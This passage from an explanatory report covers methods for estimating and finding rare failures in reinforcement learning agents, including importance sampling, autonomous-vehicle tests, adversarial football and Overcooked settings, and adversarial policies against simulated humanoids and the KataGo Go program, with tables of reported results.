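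In the two-pose example, suppose the predictor wrongly rates the crouched pose as so safe that only one episode in 10,000 starts there. Each fall from a crouch then has a weight of 1,000. A test of 100,000 episodes has a 92% chance of including no such fall, in which case the estimate will typically be around a tenth of the true rate. Most of the remaining tests include one such fall, and their estimates are about 11 times the true rate. These errors cancel over many repetitions, so the estimate is still unbiased, but a company that runs the test once will probably conclude that its robot is about ten times safer than it is.

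Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed something similar in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. One of their tests used a controller that had to keep a pendulum from falling to the left or right. An older importance sampling method, included for comparison, learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure probability were 54% too low on average and varied little over ten trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

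Uesato and colleagues describe several safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it, because an underestimate can leave a dangerous setting with almost no chance of being selected. For the humanoid, they used a type of network that compares each pose with the 32 most similar poses in its training data and raises the predicted risk when none is a close match. They also suggest running random testing alongside the guided method and using the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

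Running both random and guided testing protects a tester from wasting effort more than from missing a failure. If random testing finds no failures, the tester has to rely on the guided estimate, and an error in the predictor would then go unnoticed.

The best evidence that the assumption held in these two tasks is that the guided estimates agreed with the results of millions of random episodes. If the predictor had overlooked a major kind of failure, the estimates would usually have been too low. But this check requires the random testing that the method is supposed to replace, so nobody could carry it out for an agent that fails once in a billion episodes.

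### Later work on robots and vehicles

Researchers on automated driving now often call the shortage of failures the "curse of rarity", a name Liu and Feng (2024) gave it in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Much of the later work gets around the shortage by measuring how close an agent came to failing, rather than by using weaker agents. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated driving, so they provide far more data. Using near misses requires a sensible measure of how close the agent came to failing, such as the distance to the nearest car.

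Delecki and colleagues use such a measure in their method, which also changes what happens at every step of an episode instead of only at the start. This covers failures that depend on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who speeds up and then slows down in front of a car. However, the weights of all the steps multiply, so a weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives the episode a weight of almost 14,000. A few episodes with weights this large can dominate an estimate.

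They tested the method on four control systems with 50,000 simulated episodes per estimate. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| System | Failure probability | Error, random testing | Error, guided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0020% | 81% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 0.0059% | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 0.0022% | 54% | 18% |
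| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.0066% | 74% | 9% |

The pendulum and the car followed fixed rules rather than learned behaviour. The method only requires running a controller and observing the result, so it could also be applied to a learned policy, but these results don't show how well it would work there.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a reinforcement learning policy that controlled a simulated four-legged robot on varying terrain. They trained a risk model on the robot's own falls, treating the last four time steps before each fall as dangerous. They then used the model to select difficult terrain and weighted the results.

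The robot's estimated failure rate, based on about 120,000 episodes, was one fall in every 2,800. Random testing of that length would have produced about 43 falls, whereas the robot fell at least 681 times on the selected terrain. It failed about 40 times as often as the median humanoid, which helps explain why a risk model could learn from the robot's own falls.

The same researchers also tested a real robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to put a banana on a plate. They ran 50 trials and estimated a failure rate of 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. Because the weights were uneven, the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only about 12. Selecting difficult situations saves trials only if the weights stay reasonably even.

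Two studies of automated driving show the difference between finding failures and estimating their rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added errors to the truck's measurement of the other vehicle's position, so the attack changed the truck's observations, not the road.

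A simulated truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, which by the 3/N rule puts its collision rate below about 0.15% under those conditions. A reinforcement learning adversary then caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 simulations. The adversary used sequences of errors that were far less likely than ordinary ones, so this result doesn't show that the truck is dangerous. A second method, which stayed closer to realistic errors, caused nine collisions in 300 simulations, and in four of those the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Neither method's collision rate is an estimate of how often the truck would crash on the road.

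In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often Autoware, an open-source driving system made up of separate software modules, crashes in a simulated version of a test track in Michigan. The surrounding cars made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. After about 3,500 episodes, each at most one lap of the route, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

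Random testing would quickly reveal that a system crashes every 330 miles. A more efficient method would matter much more for a car about as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles. Random testing would take about a million miles without a crash to show that a car was at least that safe.

The test also revealed specific faults. For example, the car sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after steering around a vehicle entering it, but only if the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

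The estimated crash rate is reliable only if the simulated traffic is realistic, because weighting corrects for the tester's choices but not for errors in the simulation of human driving. Liu and colleagues checked that their simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones (2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation, compared with 3.00 in reality). But they gave Autoware the exact positions of the surrounding vehicles, bypassing the part of the system that detects them, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect another car.

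## Failures from changed starting positions in football and cooking games

The starting position in a team game includes every player on both sides, whereas a humanoid's starting pose involves only one body. How well an agent plays from that position also depends on its teammates and opponents. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced MADRID, a method that searches simulated football for starting positions from which a very strong agent plays badly.

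### An agent trained for 45 days

The target was TiZero, then the leading agent for the 11-a-side game in Google Research Football. A match in this simulator lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes. A single neural network controls all ten outfield players, and the game's software controls the goalkeeper. The network chooses each player's action based on that player's own observations. The 19 possible actions include sprinting, passing and shooting.

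In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) first trained their agent on ten scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, its players and the ball started close to the opponent's goal, and in the hardest it faced a full team. The agent then trained by self-play, at first mostly against its most recent saved version and later against all its earlier versions. In the later phase, it played most often against the versions it found hardest to beat. For example, a version that it beat half the time came up 25 times as often as one that it beat 90% of the time.

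Training TiZero took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics chips. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation against other football programs, it won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%. It also ranked first on a public leaderboard, where it won 95.8% of its matches. Two years later, *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still used it as a baseline.

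### A search that covers the whole pitch

An environment setting in MADRID consists of the starting coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball, 42 numbers in all. A search for the single worst setting might keep finding variations of the same weakness, so Samvelyan and colleagues used a quality-diversity search. This method looks for many high-scoring solutions that differ in some chosen way, in this case the ball's starting position.

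Their method builds on a well-known quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores the worst setting found so far for each cell. MADRID does this separately for each of 51 reference policies, which are other agents that serve as a comparison for TiZero. Of these, 48 are versions of TiZero saved during its training, and three are simple bots that come with the game. The archive therefore has room for 160 × 51 = 8,160 settings. The search works as follows:

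1. Fill part of the archive with settings in which the players and the ball start at random points.
2. Pick a stored setting, along with its reference policy, and shift the players and the ball by random amounts.
3. Estimate TiZero's regret in the new setting.
4. Find the cell that contains the ball's new position. Store the new setting there if the cell is empty or if its current setting has a lower estimated regret.
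5. Return to step 2.

A run lasted 5,000 rounds and took about eight and a half days. To improve the choice of new settings, Samvelyan and colleagues combined MAP-Elites with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Everett and colleagues used to find bad race tracks. Like the maze search, MADRID doesn't need access to the agent's network.

### Estimating regret with weaker agents

Nobody knows the best achievable result from a given football position, so MADRID uses the reference policy's result instead. The reference policy plays against TiZero from the chosen position. TiZero then takes over the reference policy's team and plays against itself from the same position. Each episode ends if a goal is scored, and the result is 1 if that team scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if neither side scores within 128 steps.

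estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

Each V is an average over four episodes. Suppose the reference policy scores in three episodes and the fourth is goalless, for an average of 0.75. From the same position, TiZero scores in one episode, concedes in another, and the other two are goalless, for an average of 0. The estimated regret is 0.75. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the reference policy scores in every episode and TiZero concedes in every episode.

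Estimating regret avoids a problem in Everett and colleagues' resource game, where the reward could be low simply because there was little to collect. If a position is so bad that any team would concede from it, both averages are −1 and the estimated regret is 0.

No reference policy can do better than the best possible policy, so the true difference between the two averages can't exceed TiZero's true regret. Even a weak reference policy can therefore reveal a mistake. A low estimate is less informative, because TiZero and the reference policy may both be playing badly.

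### Own goals, offside passes and slow attackers

In random settings, the average estimated regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero played a little better than the reference policies even when the players were scattered across the pitch. But in about 90% of the settings that MADRID found, the weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining episodes were goalless.

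Like the humanoid's 3%, the 90% figure applies only to settings the search selected. But it suggests that TiZero's problems aren't confined to one part of the pitch. MADRID found settings with high estimated regret for ball positions all over the pitch, though the estimates tended to be highest when the ball started near the goal the reference policy was attacking.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched play in the settings with the highest scores and identified 11 kinds of mistake. In the most striking one, TiZero's players shot into their own goal for no apparent reason. From the same positions, the reference policies counterattacked and often scored.

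TiZero also often passed to teammates who were clearly offside. A player is offside if they are in the opponents' half and closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent, and a pass to them gives the other team a free kick. The reference policies kept the ball in these situations, ran towards the goal and scored.

TiZero's third weakness was defending against slow-running opponents. Its players sprint all the time, and they defend mainly by getting in an opponent's way instead of tackling. In one example, an attacker moves slowly past three of them and scores. TiZero's other mistakes included shooting from a narrow angle, hesitating in front of goal, and sprinting back and forth without purpose.

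In the slow-attacker example, the regret estimate counts a weakness in TiZero's defence as a failure of its attack. TiZero is the defending team in both matches, and the reference policy gains its advantage by attacking slowly, which TiZero defends against poorly. TiZero always sprints when it attacks, so it never exploits this weakness. Against a team that tackled properly, attacking slowly might be no better than sprinting.

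Samvelyan and colleagues conclude from the offside passes that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. Lin and colleagues' examples make this less clear. In one, TiZero's defenders form a line high up the pitch and catch an attacker offside, and in another a forward times a run to stay onside. TiZero's observations also include a marker for teammates who may be offside, so it had the information it needed. Perhaps its players had learned to position themselves so well in ordinary matches that they rarely had to decide whether to pass to someone offside. TiZero could then appear to understand the rule until someone else chose its players' starting positions.

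### Whether such positions arise in matches

Samvelyan and colleagues didn't restrict the search to positions that could arise in a match, and they don't report how often similar positions occur in one. If all 20 outfield players start at random points, the one closest to a given goal has a 50% chance of being an attacker. That player is offside unless the ball is even closer to the goal. Real teams move together and try to stay onside, so the random settings contain far more chances for an offside pass than a normal match.

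TiZero was trained on some unusual starts. Its early scenarios changed the positions of the players and the ball, and its training episodes began with every player acting at random for a period. But the later stages of training were full matches, in which the players would rarely be scattered as they are in MADRID's random settings.

Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, meaning that TiZero's teamwork had adapted too closely to its training conditions and familiar opponents. This may be part of the explanation, but unfamiliar positions alone can't explain the failures, since TiZero still did slightly better than the reference policies from random positions.

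Some of the mistakes don't depend on an unusual starting position. TiZero always sprints, so a slow attacker could trouble it in any match. The own goals are harder to judge, because Lin and colleagues' match statistics don't count them separately.

A tester could answer the question by starting the search from positions recorded in real matches and allowing only small shifts. Uesato and colleagues did something similar when they took the humanoid's starting poses from recordings of another agent. If weaker policies still outperformed TiZero from these positions, that would be much better evidence that its weaknesses matter in ordinary play.

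### Lucky settings

The football simulator is partly random, so the same shot may go in once and miss the next time. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore average each result over four repetitions, but luck can still mislead the search, as it could in the mazes.

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes this as a general problem with MAP-Elites. A setting with a lucky score stays in the archive until another setting beats that score, and the replacement may have been even luckier. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replayed controllers that MAP-Elites had stored for a simulated hopping robot and found that they performed worse than the archive recorded. Each controller had entered the archive after a single episode, so four repetitions are an improvement.

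Four episodes may still be too few. Suppose that TiZero and a reference policy each score half the time from a certain kind of position and never concede, so the true regret is zero. With four episodes each, there is a 3.5% chance that the estimated regret is 0.75 or more. If the search tries 30 such settings in one cell, there is a 66% chance that at least one estimate reaches 0.75 and a 99% chance that at least one reaches 0.5. The archive would then show a policy that is weaker overall outperforming TiZero in a setting where the two are equally good.

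Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods, which help separate luck from real weaknesses. The random baseline averaged slightly below zero, but it keeps no archive and so can't accumulate lucky scores. The difference between this average and the 90% figure is therefore partly due to selection.

The targeted baseline is a better comparison. It keeps an archive, as MADRID does, but draws each new setting from scratch instead of altering a stored one. It matched MADRID early in the search and then fell behind. Since luck should inflate the baseline's scores too, MADRID's lead suggests it found positions that were worse for TiZero. This isn't conclusive, because altering stored settings may also lead the search towards positions where luck affects the results more.

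The highest estimate that Samvelyan and colleagues mention is 1.75, which means that seven of the eight episodes went as badly as possible for TiZero and the other was goalless. If each team were equally likely to score, concede or do neither, an estimate of at least 1.75 would occur by chance about once in 730 settings, and the search covered thousands. Results from most positions probably vary less than this assumes, but the true value for this setting is still likely to be below 1.75.

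The reference policy in that case was number 48 of the 48 saved versions of TiZero, so it was probably very similar to the target. If the two were identical, the true difference between them would be zero in every setting, and any positive score in the archive would be due to luck. Running MADRID with TiZero as its own reference policy would therefore show how much luck contributes to the scores.

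Another remedy is to test the stored settings again. Flageat and Cully re-evaluate each stored solution 512 times and use the median. They warn that averaging over a fixed number of repetitions works only if the number is large enough. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 repetitions for the standard method of this type. Samvelyan and colleagues ran each search with three random seeds, but this doesn't remove the bias, because all three searches would favour settings that scored well by chance.

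None of this casts doubt on the mistakes themselves, since an own goal is a mistake even if it happens in only one episode out of four. The figures of 90% and 70% are less certain and may well be too high.

### What short episodes leave out

An episode of 128 steps is about 13 seconds of a five-minute match. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this length to evaluate TiZero in specific positions, since a goal soon after the start is easier to trace to the starting position than one two minutes later.

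The disadvantage is that a slow attack earns no credit unless it produces a goal within those 13 seconds. TiZero's training gave it little incentive to score quickly, because rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a goal at step 128 kept 88% of its value. Some apparent failures to take a chance may therefore be slower attacks that the episode cut off. In his thesis, Samvelyan attributes the goalless episodes to the randomness of the game, but the time limit probably contributes too.

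A short episode also gives TiZero little history to use. Its network stores information from earlier steps, which can help it work out an opponent's strategy. Halfway through a match, TiZero would have observed its opponents for 1,500 steps, but it starts a MADRID episode with no earlier observations. It might therefore make mistakes there that it wouldn't make later in a match.

### Misplaced onions and dishes

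Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, allowed only changes that could have come about in normal play. They used a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions into a pot, collect the finished soup in a dish and deliver it. Every counter is empty at the standard start. The adversary may make up to three changes before the game begins, and each change must be one of the following:

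- put an onion on an empty counter that the cooks can reach
- put a dish on an empty counter that the cooks can reach
- put one or more onions into an empty pot

The adversary's goal is to find the starting state ŝ₀ with the lowest expected total reward ρ for the agent's policy π:

minimise ρ(π, ŝ₀), with at most 3 changes from the standard start

Testing every possibility would take too long. With 20 empty counters, for example, there are 9,120 ways to place three objects if each is an onion or a dish. Playing 100 games of 800 steps with each arrangement would take about 73 times as many steps as Wang and Liu used to train an agent.

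They therefore used a shortcut. They recorded the agent playing from the standard start and noted its preferred action a\* at each step. They then estimated how much each change to the kitchen would reduce the probability of that action:

J(ŝ₀) = Σ [∂π(a\*ₜ | sₜ) / ∂sₜ] · (s₀ − ŝ₀), summed over the recorded steps t

The game has only whole onions, but the network's inputs are ordinary numbers, so the derivative exists. If an onion on a certain counter is predicted to lower the probability by 0.05 at each of 800 steps, its score is 40. The attack scores each change separately and combines the highest-scoring ones. It leaves out changes that often appear in the recorded games, because the agent is already used to them.

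Unlike MADRID, this attack needs access to the agent's network. It also assumes that the misplaced objects stay where they are, and that an agent that acts differently will do worse. The second assumption may not hold, since a good agent might change its plan because an onion is already within reach. Wang and Liu checked the effect by running the agent in the altered kitchens and measuring its actual reward.

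### Agents trained with the same partner or many

Wang and Liu tested two types of agent, with five agents of each type, in six kitchen layouts of varying difficulty. The self-play agents trained by controlling both cooks. The others trained by fictitious co-play, in which an agent trains with a varied group of partners. Here the group consisted of four separately trained partners, each in three versions with different levels of skill. In the tests, a single agent controlled both cooks.

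The attack greatly reduced the reward of both types of agent in every layout, and the self-play agents scored almost nothing in two layouts. The agents trained with varied partners resisted the attack significantly better, although they sometimes scored lower in the normal kitchen. Wang and Liu attribute this resistance to the wider range of situations that varied partners had led them into during training.

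Like the mazes that defeated several agents, these settings also affected agents they weren't designed for. Kitchens designed to defeat one agent reduced other agents' performance less, but still more than random changes did.

The next table gives average scores from a later comparison, after both types had trained by self-play in the normal kitchen for several million more steps. "Random" means changes picked at random from the permitted list.

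| Layout | Self-play: normal | Random | Attack | Varied partners: normal | Random | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 | 88 | 37 | 366 | 235 | 121 |
| Cross | 400 | 36 | 5 | 399 | 76 | 19 |
| Double Rings | 325 | 54 | 39 | 328 | 45 | 38 |
| Double Counters | 305 | 30 | 9 | 324 | 38 | 7 |
| Matrix | 321 | 47 | 11 | 308 | 17 | 1 |
| Clear Div. | 550 | 24 | 5 | 631 | 46 | 5 |

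After the additional self-play, agents that had trained with varied partners were clearly more resistant in only two layouts, Coordination Ring and Cross. The protection from varied training may therefore be lost when that training ends, or at least when other training replaces it.

Random changes to the starting position alone reduced the self-play agents' scores by 74% to 96%. Testing the agents with a few onions left around the kitchen would have revealed the problem almost immediately, whereas random testing would take more than 100,000 episodes to find the humanoid's failures. The attack made the problem worse, but the agents failed mainly because they had always started in the same kitchen with nothing lying around.

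Every altered kitchen could arise in normal play, which makes the result more relevant to practice than one based on scattered footballers. Such kitchens may still be rare. An agent that cooks efficiently might never leave an onion on a distant counter, and the attack is designed to avoid changes that the agent often sees. But a person sharing the kitchen could easily leave one there.

### A two-stage defence

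Wang and Liu point out that practising in the altered kitchens may not help an agent that is so badly disrupted that it never delivers any soup, because it then receives no reward to learn from. Their defence, Boosted Adversarial Training, therefore begins by teaching the agent to act roughly as it would in the normal kitchen.

In the first stage, the agent learns from 20 recorded games. The researchers add the misplaced objects to its recorded observations and train it to give action probabilities similar to its original ones. They make these target probabilities slightly less certain so that the agent doesn't learn to ignore the objects. With two possible actions, for instance, a probability of 90% becomes about 81%. The agent also keeps practising its original behaviour in the normal kitchen.

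The second stage was ordinary reinforcement learning for 8 million steps on a mix of normal and altered kitchens. For each agent, the attack had produced five of the altered kitchens, and the other five had random changes.

Wang and Liu compared this with training an agent on the same mixture of kitchens without the first stage ("varied starts" in the table). They also tested RADIAL, an existing defence against small changes to an agent's observations. These are the average scores under attack:

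| Layout | Self-play, no defence | RADIAL | Varied starts | Two-stage, self-play | Two-stage, varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 37 | 103 | 221 | 197 | 309 |
| Cross | 5 | 51 | 91 | 196 | 206 |
| Double Rings | 39 | 15 | 154 | 138 | 179 |
| Double Counters | 9 | 53 | 88 | 99 | 121 |
| Matrix | 11 | 15 | 106 | 108 | 58 |
| Clear Div. | 5 | 25 | 114 | 248 | 289 |

The two-stage defence helped in every layout and also raised scores in the normal kitchens. In Clear Div., for example, the normal score of the agents trained with varied partners rose from 631 to 759. RADIAL gave some protection in most layouts but lowered normal scores considerably, which is unsurprising because it was designed for a different kind of attack.

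The benefit of the first stage is less consistent. Under attack, the two-stage defence was clearly better than varied starts for self-play agents only in Cross and Clear Div. In the other four layouts, the differences either were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores or favoured varied starts. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from practising in untidy kitchens.

The retraining results also show that the original agents' failures were avoidable despite the misplaced objects. With random changes in Clear Div., the original, undefended self-play agents scored 24 on average, while the best retrained agents scored 468. The original agents' regret in these kitchens must therefore have averaged at least 444.

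Wang and Liu don't say whether they ran the attack again on the retrained agents or reused the old kitchens. They appear to have run it again, because the retrained agents still did worse under attack than with random changes, even though they had practised in some of the kitchens from the original attack. Even agents trained with both the two-stage defence and varied partners lost between 32% and 83% of their normal score, depending on the layout.

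## Opponents that defeat stronger agents

The misplaced onions in the Overcooked study were part of the agents' environment. An opponent also counts as part of the environment if it chooses its actions according to a fixed policy.

### How an opponent becomes part of the environment

Suppose a runner has to get past a blocker. From a certain position, the blocker steps left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, so a runner that goes left will meet it 70% of the time. A gate that closes at random 70% of the time would affect the runner in the same way. In general, if the agent takes action a in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ is

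P(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the opponent's actions b

Here σ is the opponent's policy and T describes the rules of the game. With σ fixed, the result depends only on s and a, as it would with no opponent. Changing σ changes the probabilities, so choosing an opponent means choosing the environment. If the opponent remembers earlier moves, s has to include its memory. If the opponent keeps learning, the environment changes over time.

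An attacker can treat a fixed agent as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. This takes many games against the agent but no knowledge of its network. *Adversarial Policies* argues that a fixed agent is a realistic target, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

An agent can lose to an adversary without making a mistake. In driving, for example, another car can cause a crash that even the best driver couldn't avoid. The studies in this section therefore use two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium strategy, that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random, which on average wins as often as it loses. An agent that does much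 worse than the guaranteed result against some opponent must be making mistakes.

Nobody can calculate perfect play for a game as complex as Go, so every Go program has weaknesses that a stronger player could exploit. An opponent is more interesting if it beats a strong agent but loses to much weaker agents.

### Winning without standing up

The researchers behind *Adversarial Policies* attacked simulated humanoids that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play. The humanoids played three games:

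- **You Shall Not Pass:** a runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker tries to stop it.
- **Kick and Defend:** a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
- **Sumo Humans:** two wrestlers try to stay standing until the other falls.

Each victim, the agent under attack, had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. They used a standard learning algorithm and received a reward only at the end of each game. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

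The table gives the opponents' win rates against the median victim in each game.

| Game | Normal opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In the first two games, the adversary never stood up. In a 2020 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Adam Gleave described an adversarial goalkeeper that fell over and wriggled on the ground without trying to block the ball, yet the kicker still failed to kick it.

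The clearest result comes from You Shall Not Pass, where a blocker that did nothing or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so the runner could normally cover the distance without falling. In Kick and Defend, the same kinds of opponents won 30% to 50% of games. The kicker was already unreliable, and the normal goalkeeper won 80% of games.

In the sumo game, a wrestler that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against the other two victims. The victims had also trained under a slightly different rule, in which the game was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. The researchers changed this to a loss for the wrestler that fell.

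Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a separate attempt to reproduce the attacks. Its adversary won 81% of games in Kick and Defend, but in sumo the win rates were 70%, 12% and 36% against three victims. The sumo attack's success seems to depend heavily on the victim.

### A runner that can't see its opponent

An adversary on the ground might win simply by getting in the way. To test this, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start. The runner's network stayed the same, but it could no longer observe what the other player was doing. These are the runner's win rates in You Shall Not Pass:

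| | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes its opponent | 52% | 14% |
| Runner doesn't observe its opponent | 22% | 99% |

Hiding the opponent made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must have won through its effect on the runner's observations. These observations were accurate, because the adversary really was lying on the ground in a strange position, whereas earlier attacks on Atari agents altered the screen images.

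A policy that ignored the opponent could win 99% of games against this adversary, while the original runner won 14%, so the runner's regret was at least 0.85. More information never makes an ideal decision-maker do worse, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner hadn't learned to ignore its opponent's position when it was irrelevant.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares the results to rock-paper-scissors. The adversary usually beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker. The normal blocker usually beats the runner that can't observe its opponent, which in turn beats the adversary. No single ranking can describe these four policies. This is surprising because such cycles are absent or less pronounced in human sport, where a professional footballer can reliably beat an amateur.

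### Unfamiliar opponents and larger bodies

The researchers also examined the victims' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an observation. They recorded a victim's activations over 20,000 timesteps against each opponent, fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, and used the model to calculate how unusual the activations against the other opponents were.

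Adversaries produced the most unusual activations in their victims, but opponents that moved at random produced nearly as unusual ones. Random opponents almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo, so an unfamiliar opponent isn't enough to make a victim fail. Through training, the adversaries had found particular unfamiliar positions that led victims to make bad decisions. In sumo, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activations as unusual as those from random opponents, so unusual activations would be a poor warning sign there.

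An adversary might be able to confuse a victim in more ways if more of the victim's observations depend on the adversary's body. To test this, the researchers repeated the sumo game with four-legged robots called Ants. A victim observes 24 numbers describing the joints of a humanoid opponent but only 15 for an Ant, and the adversary won much less often with Ants. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because the experiment compares only two bodies, and a four-legged robot may fall less easily for reasons unrelated to what it observes.

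### Retraining the runner

Training the runner against the adversary for 20 million timesteps reduced the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents equally mostly avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

A new adversary trained against the retrained runner won 88% of games against it and 76% against the original runner. The new adversary lay on the ground so that the runner tripped over it, whereas the first had made the runner fall without touching it.

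Gleave takes this change as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust. The win rate doesn't support that, since the new adversary won at least as often as the first. But tripping an opponent is closer to ordinary blocking than confusing it from a distance is, so retraining may have removed one kind of weakness and left another.

These humanoids also played worse than people would, so limited ability might have caused their failures. A stronger test required an agent that played far better than any human.

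### Attacking a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a board, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, which was created by David Wu and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo plays like a weak professional without any search, and better than any human with more than about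 128 visits.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. They made three main changes to KataGo's usual method of learning by self-play:

1. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play assumes that both players think alike, which would have been wrong here.
2. The adversary started with a random network, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player.
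3. Since a random network almost always loses to KataGo, it first played early versions from KataGo's training. It moved on to a harder version whenever it won often enough, and later faced versions that searched more.

This attack needs more access than the humanoid one, because the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position. Anyone can do that, since KataGo is free to download.

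Training the first adversary took 20 days on one graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, the adversary's scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring much of the territory it seemed to control. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% just before it lost.

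This attack arguably exploited only a scoring technicality, and it stopped working once KataGo used a modest amount of search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost every game. They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, and this adversary found a much more serious weakness.

### The ring trap

The second adversary builds a small group of stones that appears doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that gradually form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

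KataGo could easily save its stones, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured. In one game, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring, using moves that someone with only a few months' experience might have found.

Wang and colleagues found good evidence that the ring itself causes KataGo to misjudge these positions. They took positions containing a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones, without affecting which groups were safe, the best next move or who was winning. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Inside the network, the clearest differences were in a few parts of layer 26 out of about 40, and later training on ring positions changed the same parts, though the original error may arise in an earlier layer.

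The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which is about six years on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's own training, and a later estimate of KataGo's costs lowers the share to 10%. These are the adversary's win rates when it used 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
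| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates are uncertain because each comes from only 50 games. With 10 million visits, the true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%. But search clearly helps overall. Of ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits.

Even so, search isn't a practical solution. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary had also trained against opponents that searched more deeply, and it learned to set its traps further ahead. KataGo made its decisive mistake about 8 moves before the capture when it used 10 million visits, compared with about 6 when it searched less. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

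KataGo can also lose from a winning position without facing an adversary. The researchers built an unusual position by hand, in which Black can always win by joining its groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The starting position alone caused this failure, as it did TiZero's in football.

### Beginners beat the adversary, and people can copy it

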